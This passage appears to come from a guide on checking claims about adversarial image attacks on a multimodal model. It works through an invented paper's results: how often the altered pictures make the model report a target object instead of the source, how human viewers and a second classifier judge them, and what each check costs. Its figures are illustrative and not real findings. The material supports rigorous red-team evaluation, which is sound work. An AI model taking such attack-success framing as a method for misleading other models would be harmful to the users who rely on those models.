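| Answers about the altered picture | Pictures |
|---|---|
| At least one answer makes no sense as language | 2 |
| The model does not confirm the target | 12 |
| It confirms the target, but does not name it as the main object or still reports the source | 39 |
| It names the target, confirms it and denies the source | 41 |

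The model confirms the target in 80 of the 94 pictures, or 85%, close to the paper's 90%. It denies the source in 45 of those 80. All three conditions hold in 41 pictures, or 44% of the 94. With so few pictures, the 95% interval for that share is wide, from 34% to 54%.

The 41 also depends on which names count. Zhang and colleagues accept plurals and clear synonyms but not broader or narrower terms, so under their rule a breed name would not count as naming a cat. A looser rule would raise the success rate for the same pictures. The three questions produce only 282 short answers about the altered pictures, which one person could read in an hour, so there is no need to rely on a language model's scoring alone.

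The original claim is about pictures that both mislead the model and keep their content for people, so one more number is needed. Of the 41 complete replacements, 39 also kept their name in the viewing test. The claim that survives all six checks is:

For 39 of 94 pictures, the attacked model identified the target instead of the source, while people still gave the picture its original name. Many of the changes were visible, and a separate classifier rarely identified the target.

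### What the checks cost, and which to drop

Asking about the LPIPS settings takes an email. Measuring the crop, the JPEG copy and the noise takes minutes on an ordinary computer, as does computing a second metric. Asking the attacked model three questions about each of 200 pictures takes 600 requests. Fazlija and colleagues put the price of having GPT-4o rate one image at about $0.0017 in June 2025. At that price, all 600 would cost about a dollar. The classifier is free to run, but finding real photographs of every target and making the blends may take an afternoon.

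Paying the viewers is the main expense. Fazlija and colleagues paid £9 an hour, and at that rate 20 people for half an hour each cost £90, before platform fees and payments to those who fail the opening checks. In their six experiments, only about half to two thirds of the people invited were included in the results.

It makes sense to query the attacked model before paying viewers. If the attack had fully replaced the source in only 2 of the 94 pictures, viewers would have little left to judge. With more successes, they can concentrate on those pictures.

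When resources are short, the second metric is the first check to drop, because the viewing test and the classifier check the same things more directly. The classifier can go next if the paper limits its claim to the attacked model. The evaluator should shrink the viewing test before dropping it. If 29 of 30 randomly chosen photographs kept their labels, the interval would run from 83% to 99%, at about a third of the cost. An evaluator who drops the viewers must also drop the claim that "the content is unchanged for people". There is hardly ever a reason to skip the LPIPS settings, the harmless edits or the separate questions, because they take little effort.

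The next table gives the least evidence for each kind of claim, and what the invented paper may say after the checks.

| Claim | Least evidence that supports it | The invented paper |
|---|---|---|
| People do not notice the change | Viewers judge altered and unaltered pictures, and their answers differ by less than a limit set in advance | Not supported: 34% of altered pictures looked edited, against 8% of unaltered ones |
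| People see the same content | Separate groups of viewers name each version in their own words, with an interval for the share of unchanged names | Supported: 97 of 100, interval 91.5% to 99.0% |
| The attacked model recognises the target | The model reports the target in the altered picture but not in the original; "instead of the source" also requires it to deny the source | Supported: 80 of 94 for the target, 41 of 94 for full replacement |
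| Other models recognise the target | Models with a different design and training find it more often than in noisy copies, after passing a test on real target pictures | Not supported: 3 of 100, against 1 of 100 with noise |
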